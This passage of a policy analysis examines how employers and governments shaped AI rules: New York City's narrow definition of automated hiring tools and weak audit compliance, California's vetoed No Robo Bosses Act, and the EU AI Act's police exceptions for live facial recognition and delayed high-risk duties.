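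| Shared audits | Vendor may use data from its customers | Allowed if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool | Same, with worked examples |
| Ratio for scores | Compares average scores | Compares shares above the median | Same as December |
| Kinds of software | Only models refined with training and testing data or similar checks | Same | That condition dropped |

The weight test produces odd results. Data & Society, a research institute, asked about a tool that counts for 20 percent of a decision when eight other factors count for 10 percent each. The law covers that tool because it outweighs every other factor. The law does not cover a tool that counts for 40 percent if an interview also counts for 40 percent. In a comment posted on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), the New York Civil Liberties Union pointed out that an employer could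 use two equally weighted algorithms and the law would cover neither.

In practice, few employers assign weights. A recruiter looks at a score, a résumé and perhaps a recorded interview together and forms an impression. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, told the department that such tools were very rarely the only or main factor and were almost never used to overrule a recruiter.

### Who asked for which words

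The weight test was already in the department's first draft, so it can't have come from comments on the drafts. Employers may have pressed for it earlier. In January 2023 a coalition of civil-rights and community groups, including the Freelancers Union, wrote to Mayor Eric Adams that business interests had encouraged regulators to write an extremely narrow definition. The coalition named no company and cited no document in the letter, which the department published in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

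City procedure might have led officials to choose a narrow test even without lobbying. Before the department could propose the rule, the city's lawyers had to certify that it was, as far as practicable, "narrowly drawn to achieve its stated purpose," and the mayor's office had to certify that it kept compliance costs down. Both did so on September 19, 2022.

The comments probably caused one change to the definition. In December the department deleted "or modify", which it said gave the definition "greater focus". With those words, the law would have covered a recruiter who lowered her opinion of a candidate after seeing a poor score. The Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, had asked for a wider definition, not a narrower one. *SHRM Seeks More Guidance on NYC AI Regulations* (Maurer 2022) reports that the Society for Human Resource Management,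 whose members run personnel departments, wanted more guidance on the definition. Employers are therefore the most likely source of the deletion, although the society's request doesn't show that it wanted those two words removed. ADP, a payroll company that supplies hiring software, had praised the September wording, which included "modify".

Employers then asked for much more. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the department to strike the second and third situations, so that the rule covered only tools that made the decision alone. It also wanted an exception for software that searches résumés. Both the Chamber and ADP asked the department to allow internal auditors again. NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system, twice requested an exemption for health care. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted jobs in a year and objected to waiting ten business days before screening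 them. The department refused all of these requests.

Employers and software companies got part of the delay they wanted. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the department put off enforcement first to April and then to July 5. Employers therefore had about three months between the final rule and enforcement. ADP and HireVue, which sells interview software, had requested six months, and the Chamber wanted twelve.

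The shared audit was a more useful gain. HireVue had argued in October that its customers should be able to rely on an audit of its product without paying for their own, and the December draft largely allowed this. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an association of large federal contractors, then asked whether an employer with plenty of its own data could still use a shared audit. The final rule includes an example in which it can, provided that it adds its data to the pool. Shared audits save small firms money, but pooling can hide bias. Parity, another auditing company, described a tool that treats nurses fairly but discriminates among engineers. If an audit combines the two groups, the nurses' results can mask the bias among engineers.

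Businesses were divided over the definition. BABL AI, Credo AI and TruEra, which audit or test AI, agreed with the civil-rights groups that it was too narrow. They had good technical reasons, and a wider law would also have increased demand for audits. The department accepted several of their smaller points. It switched to the median after TruEra recommended a similar change, and it required employers to publish the number of applicants behind each scoring rate after BABL AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for this. Credo AI had complained that a program matching keywords in a résumé to a job description would escape the law because it had not been trained on data, and the final rule dropped the training condition.

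None of this changed the weight test. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, asked the department to delete it, predicting that employers would call every decision holistic, with no factor outweighing the rest. Data & Society wanted the law to cover every algorithmic score, whatever weight the employer gave it. The department kept its original wording despite these requests and the Chamber's. A draft rule seems to have some of the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found for existing policy in Washington.

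Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who had taken part in the debate over the law, told the department that software vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the conversation, and that job seekers, whom the law was meant to protect, were "conspicuously missing". Olson's theory would predict this, since people look for work for only a few months and most never learn that software scored them.

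### 18 audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues measured compliance a few months after the law took effect. They started with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits, and removed businesses unlikely to have a presence in or near the city. They then chose 391 at random. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for each employer's audit and notice as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

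The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. The sample deliberately included some employers that had already complied, so the rate among all the city's employers may have been lower. But the students didn't submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers sent by email.

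The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons the students found nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its tool wasn't covered, or might have sent its notice by mail, all of which could be legal. It might also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, have paid for an audit and withheld it, or have posted everything where the students couldn't find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the public can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

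When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. Another employer in the sample posted an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it argued that its software wasn't an automated employment decision tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet people who work in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail that test. Several auditing firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day at the top rate. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to federal regulators and rejected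 applicants, and losing a discrimination case could cost the employer far more.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions, but that some employers had stopped using the tools anyway. The law therefore had some effect, but nobody knows whether the employers that stopped had biased software or were only being legally cautious.

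### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, covering how the department handled complaints and reviewed individual companies. The department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, a website about AI audits.

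The 17 violations were only potential ones because the state's auditors could see that a notice or an audit was missing but, like the Cornell students, had difficulty showing that a company's tool was covered. The gap between one and 17 is still strong evidence that the department wasn't looking hard. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". A summary from his office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that the department had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

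DCI Consulting reported that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. This could bring more inspections. The City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Neither step changes the definition.

### How a definition can empty a law

Two employers can use the same software on the same kind of applicants and have different legal duties, because one tells its recruiters to put the score first and the other tells them to consider everything. The law firm Proskauer advised employers that a tool is probably outside the law if its output isn't the most significant factor. An employer can act on that advice by rewriting a page of its hiring manual, but recruiters who are short of time may keep following the score. Data & Society told the department that people in organizations usually follow such scores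 even when told to use their own judgment.

Nobody is well placed to challenge an employer that decides the law doesn't cover it. The law gave the department no power to demand a company's records on its own initiative, so it depended on complaints. An applicant could complain only if she knew that software had scored her and how much the score counted, and an employer that decides it isn't covered can skip the notice that might have told her. Repealing the law would have required a public debate and a majority of the City Council. The narrow definition let employers exempt themselves one at a time, while the law stayed on the books and the city could still claim credit for it.

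The outcome resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, but the order of events weakens the claim that employers caused it. The department proposed the decisive test itself, and employers' role in using the test is clearer than any role in writing it. The evidence that employers influenced the text is strongest for shared audits and less certain for the removal of "or modify".

A legislature can place the burden differently. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), and Colorado's October draft rules presumed that software had influenced an employer's decision if the decision matched the software's output. But a law that covers every tool also burdens trivial software, as the SEC's proposal would have done.

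### California's veto

That objection helped to defeat a broader bill in California. Senate Bill 7, from Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, and required them to give workers and job applicants written notice of the systems. Supporters called it the "No Robo Bosses Act". Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that the bill would also have barred companies from using the technology to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion. The California Chamber of Commerce and other employer groups opposed it.

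The legislature sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, and he vetoed it on October 13. He shared McNerney's worry that unregulated systems could harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied even to "the most innocuous tools". These included ordinary scheduling and workflow software, according to Fisher Phillips. Ogletree Deakins reports that he also thought the bill failed to address actual misuse directly. He cited coming rules from the state's privacy agency that "partially covered" the subject, according to Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025).

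Employers would naturally have objected that the bill was too broad, as Newsom did, so his veto is consistent with their influence. It also fits his record, since he had vetoed the license-plate bill in the same session partly because he thought its limits went too far. Legislators who wanted the same protections then had to start again with a new bill.

SB 7's ban on relying "solely" on software might have changed little, though it sounded like the bill's strictest part, because managers could have signed whatever the software recommended, as doctors can for insurers. The notice requirement would have reached far more employers, because it would have applied no matter how much weight a company gave the software. Under New York's rules, coverage depended on that weight, and employers could decide for themselves that they had nothing to disclose.

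## European Union: police, interior ministries and live facial recognition

Employers in New York benefited from a definition that a city department wrote, but Europe's police forces were closer to the drafting of the EU's AI Act. They answer to interior ministries, which are part of the national governments that vote on EU laws. Governments whose police might use live facial recognition in public places therefore helped decide whether the Act would allow it.

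The European Commission drafts EU laws, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments meet, must then agree on the text. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The AI Act that passed in 2024 bans police from using it but lets each country make exceptions, and several had done so by December 2026.

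### Four versions of the rule

The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained exceptions for the police. A slide presentation in the records of the Council of the EU lists three absolute bans in that draft, including one on "social scoring" by public authorities, and lists live identification by police separately. The draft would have let police use live identification to search for crime victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes.

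| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live use by police in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Same, with slightly wider exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Suspects police may look for | 32 kinds of crime, with a maximum sentence of three years or more | Same, plus other crimes with a maximum of five years or more | None | 16 kinds of crime, with a maximum sentence of four years or more |
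| Searches of saved images | No approval needed | No approval needed | Only with a judge's approval | Approval needed, except to put a first name to a suspect |
| National security | No exclusion | Excluded from the Act | No exclusion | Excluded from the Act |

The governments therefore had to get the three exceptions back after the Parliament's vote rather than invent them, though interior ministries may have pressed for them before 2021. Negotiators settled most of the text in December 2023, after more than 30 hours of talks, and the details in early 2024.

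### One search, step by step

The ban applies in full unless a country passes its own law permitting live use. Virginia's ban similarly applied until the legislature authorized searches. The national law can allow all three purposes or only some. A police force must then assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Recital 35*, the force also needs approval for each use, normally in advance, from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. The approval must limit when and where the force can search and whom it can look for.

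Suppose kidnappers have taken a girl, and police think they will pass through a city's main station. Officers ask a judge to let them search the station's cameras for her face from noon to six. The system compares every traveler's face with her photo, and officers check each possible match. If the police can't wait for the judge's approval, they may start at once, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

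The Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out using live facial recognition to search for suspects in ordinary crimes such as shoplifting, or to scan broadly without a specific target, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

The rules on saved images are looser. If a shop's camera records a theft, police can run the thief's picture through their database without approval, because the Act exempts the first identification of a suspect. They need approval to look for the same person in a month of station recordings, but they can start the search first and request approval within 48 hours. Early reports of the December 2023 deal said that these searches would be limited to serious crime, but the final article refers only to "a criminal offence", so the theft doesn't have to be serious. The reports may have been wrong, or the limit may have been dropped while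 officials were settling the details.

### What the governments asked for

Two sets of leaked documents show what governments wanted. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analyzed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the 27 governments' ambassadors, who prepare the Council's decisions. Henning, in *The Member States' Wish List*, published the text that the Council put forward during the December 2023 talks. Most of these requests can be checked against the Act:

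| Subject | What governments sought | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Exclusion for every kind of authority | Granted |
| Crimes that justify a live search for a suspect | 19 kinds, and some governments wanted more | 16 kinds |
| Time to request approval after an urgent start | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Rights assessment in an emergency | May follow the search | Must come first, though registration can wait |
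| Second person to confirm a match | National law may waive this for police | Granted |
| Prisons and border zones | Outside the ban (Greece) | Outside it, according to an explanatory recital |
| Sorting people by belief or ethnicity from biometric data | Allowed when linked to a specific crime | Banned, with an exception for police |
| Software that reads emotions | Banned only at work and in education | Same |

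The national-security exclusion is the governments' clearest gain. At a meeting on November 18, 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs", according to the minutes. Eight other governments, including Italy, Sweden and Hungary, later backed the French position. An unnamed source in the Parliament who was involved in the negotiations told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was one of the toughest "and we lost it". This is some of the best evidence of influence in any dispute over police technology, because France made its demand more than a year before the final deal and an organized opponent resisted it. The word "maintained" suggests that the clause was already in the governments' draft, so France may have been defending another government's idea.

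The main rival explanation is that the EU's founding treaty already leaves national security to each member state, so the Act would probably have included some such clause anyway. But the final wording applies to any type of body doing the work, including a private company. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said this wording conflicts with rulings of the EU's top court, which held in 2020 and 2022 that companies storing phone data for national security remain subject to EU law. If she is right, a court could narrow the exclusion. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, expected the exemptions to matter little in practice, because national constitutions still protect people.

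Governments were less successful on the list of crimes. In late November 2023 France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary and Greece wanted a longer one. The Council's December text proposed 19 crimes, which it described as a reduction of a list used in EU justice and home affairs. The final Act dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods but kept environmental crime. The Parliament's negotiators were probably responsible for the shorter list and the stricter rules on emergencies, since no government is on record asking for either.

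The leaked text contains more than government demands. According to its notes, the section on live identification drew on discussions with the Parliament. In one respect it was stricter than the final Act, since only a court could have approved a search. The Act went back to the Commission's wording, which also allows an independent authority to approve one.

### Other reasons for the compromise

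The Parliament gave up its full ban partly in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported in November 2023 that Parliament's negotiators were seriously considering such a trade, which would allow limited live use. The final Act bans more practices than the Commission had proposed, including the bulk copying of faces from the internet to build databases, as Clearview AI had done.

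Time pressure also worked against the ban. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and wanted a deal before the 2024 European elections. An official told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators only began on the prohibitions at six in the morning, exhausted after a night of talks. Party ties may also have helped Spain. The leader of the Parliament's Social Democrats, whose party governed Spain, supported the Council's demands at least for a while, according to Henning. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, opposed them.

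Some of the French pressure was commercial. On November 15, 2023, the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions with less concern for fundamental rights if the EU did not permit wider use. The French government also had a commercial interest in a lighter law because Mistral AI, a leading developer, is based in France.

The minutes record ambassadors speaking for whole governments, so they don't show how much an interior ministry shaped its government's position compared with, say, a justice ministry, or what police chiefs had asked the minister for. The documents show that governments influenced the Act on behalf of police. That the police themselves influenced it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because nobody else would use a power to search for kidnappers with live facial recognition.

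### The argument over live searches

The police argument for live facial recognition is speed, because a live alert might stop a kidnapping that a recording could only help to solve later. Officers already stand in stations with photographs of wanted people, and supporters see the software as a faster way to do the same work under a judge's supervision. Sweden's justice minister, Gunnar Strömmer, argued more broadly that police fighting gangs "must have access to effective tools" (Proto Thema, *The Swedish government is promoting a bill*, 2025). Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, answered fears of mass surveillance by promising "no generalised Big Brother", according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

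Civil-liberties groups answer that a live search treats every passer-by as a possible match. GFF, a German group that brings test cases on fundamental rights, makes this point in *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center*. One of Frankfurt's cameras faces the entrance of a support center for sex workers, and the center's staff say the women who come there need anonymity. The system is supposed to help find victims of trafficking and sexual exploitation, but it may make some of them afraid to ask for help.

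The two sides disagree about whether scanning a face and discarding the result harms anyone. If it doesn't, live searches do harm only through false alarms, which a strict judge can limit. If it does, each search harms thousands of people, and requiring a judge's approval only limits the number of searches. Evidence on how often live searches find the person sought would show what the public gains from them, but it would not settle that question.

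Another objection is that the line between live and saved images is arbitrary. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues in *The AI Act isn't enough* that police could film a protest and identify the marchers afterward under weaker rules. The Act tries to prevent the simplest evasion by counting short delays as live use, but it doesn't define "short" in minutes. The police did not have to win the distinction between live and saved images in the final talks, because the Commission had already drawn it in 2021.

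Critics also doubted that the Act really banned live use. The law professor Douwe Korff called the ban only an "in-principle prohibition" (Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*), and Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the Parliament, called the final text an "attack on civil rights" (Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an attack on civil rights*). Even so, the Act requires supporters of live use to win a majority in each country.

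### Countries that have authorized live use

The fight then moved to national capitals, where interior ministries had to ask for the power openly. These are the main authorizations:

| Country or state | What the law allows | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse (Germany) | State police may look for missing people, victims and people who pose a terrorist threat | Police have tested it in Frankfurt since July 2025, and a lawsuit is pending |
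| Hungary | Police may use facial recognition for any infraction | In force since 2025, but critics say it breaks the AI Act |
| Sweden | Police may look for victims, imminent threats, and suspects or convicts in serious crimes | In force since July 1, 2026 |
| Italy | Police may look for terrorists, missing people and certain victims | The government approved the decree on August 4, 2026, and live recognition was on by October |
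| Germany | Federal Police may use it against urgent danger to life or to find certain missing people | Both chambers approved it on September 25, 2026 |

Sweden's law follows the Act closely. Police need a permit from a prosecutor or a court, and in urgent cases must apply for one within 24 hours, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. The prosecutor's role may cause legal problems, since the EU's top court held in 2021 that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to approve access to phone records. Under the statute, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), police must also notify the person concerned afterward, unless they don't know who the person is.

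The German government's bill on the Federal Police did not originally include live facial recognition. The Bundestag's interior committee added it in a new section, set out in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/6990*. The first vote, in July 2026, failed on a formality because nobody had established that the required 316 members had voted yes. The bill passed in a repeat vote in September by 322 to 134 with 118 abstentions, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. Seven fewer votes in favor would have blocked it. A judge normally has to order each use of live recognition.

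Italy is the clearest case of a ministry that used a system first and sought a legal basis later. The interior ministry used facial recognition at Rome's Olympic stadium. According to IrpiMedia, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi told the Senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules, but just over two months later the data protection authority challenged its use and the ministry suspended it. The 2026 decree could supply the legal basis.

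The European Commission influenced the Italian text. On July 31, 2026, a Commission spokesperson warned that the Act's ban had only "strictly limited exceptions" (Eunews, 2026). Four days later the government approved the decree with changes, which Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) described as coming after the EU's rebuke. Parties within the governing coalition had also quarreled over the decree, so the Commission may not have been the only cause of the changes. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the approved draft still did not make clear when police may keep images they collected without the required approval. By October 1 Italy had switched on live recognition (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, 2026).

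Hungary tested the Act's limits more severely with a 2025 law that let police use facial recognition for every infraction, including jaywalking or attending a banned Pride march, according to ECNL's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. ECNL, a civil-society law group, joined others in urging the Commission to take Hungary to court. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* noted that Hungary had not invoked the national-security exclusion but could easily do so. If it did, the exclusion, which nine governments had defended in the Council, would protect a use that none of them had mentioned in the talks.

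The lawsuit in Hesse may set limits earlier. In GFF's *Klagebegruendung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the state's law has too little detail on human oversight and reporting, and that its emergency power does not meet the Act's requirements. Hesse began with six cameras and has since extended the system to two more places. Lower Saxony, Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein have introduced similar bills, so the ruling would also matter outside Hesse.

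### What businesses told the Commission

Most organizations that use AI in Europe are companies, which had no vote in the Council. Their views before the Act are on record in a public consultation the Commission ran from February to June 2020. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) studied 505 of the 1,216 contributions. They left out 460 without a named organization or person, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens.

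They built two scores, each the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The first measures concern about AI, such as whether it might endanger safety, discriminate or make mistakes. The second measures how strict a law the organization wanted, with questions on the importance of requirements for training data, record-keeping, accuracy, human oversight and the like. These are the average scores that their statistical model predicts for each group:

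| Group | Replies in the sample | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nonprofit and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and wanted a lighter law, but their average rating was still above 4, the level for "important". The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

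Technology firms scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other firms, a difference that is only weakly significant. On strictness they scored 4.06 and other firms 4.22, which is not a statistically significant difference. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology firms might accept strict rules to make the market predictable. But the sample included only 52 technology firms, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

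The study is weaker evidence about deployers than its comparison of technology and other firms suggests, because it sorted firms by industry and not by their role. A consulting firm may build AI for clients, and a software company may use AI to hire people. The study also grouped public authorities, including any police forces and public hospitals that replied, with trade unions. That group wanted the strictest law, but the authorities' own views can't be separated out.

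The questions also make it easy for a deployer to favor strict rules. Requirements on training data and accuracy fall mainly on the developer, so a retailer that buys its software could rate them "very important" without having to meet them itself. None of the twelve questions covered exemptions, which organized users usually want most. The study measures what groups said they wanted in 2020, before the Commission had written a draft, so it can't show whether any of them got it.

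### The delay of the high-risk duties

Companies complained more loudly once the law had a text. In June 2023, after the Parliament's vote, about 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Europe would fall behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI and deployers such as Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, asked for a two-year pause.

They were most worried about the duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, have a trained person oversee the system, keep logs and tell workers about systems that affect them. The Act treats some of these duties as met if a bank follows EU financial rules. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026.

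In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Parliament gave final approval to an amended version of the proposal in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The same law banned "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked images of real people.

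The Commission's proposal would have given a hiring firm or a bank a delay of up to 16 months, less than the two years the executives wanted. The executives made their request four months before the proposal, which is consistent with them influencing it. But the Commission had another reason to delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and developers gained as much as deployers did.

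Governments were more cautious about companies than they had been about their own police. The Commission also wanted to give companies more freedom to use sensitive personal data. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes the governments' resistance. Portugal wanted to require consultation with data protection authorities each time, and Latvia wanted stronger security. In November 2023, Portugal had criticized wider bans that would cover police, and Latvia had asked for a longer list of crimes that justify live searches.

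The postponement does not affect the ban on live recognition, which has applied since February 2, 2025, and exceptions still need national laws. Since August 2026, authorities have also been able to enforce rules on labeling deepfakes and on the most powerful AI models, according to McConvey (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe's technology strategy*. But the Commission's proposal postponed all the high-risk duties, including the duty to get approval for searches of saved images. Until those duties start, a police force that searches recorded footage has to follow only national law and the EU's older data protection rules for police.

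Public authorities may get even longer to comply, but the Act's extra time covers only systems already in use when the duties begin. This gives interior ministries a reason to buy early. Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* overstates the extra time by describing a "total exemption" for public authorities' high-risk systems until at least 2031.
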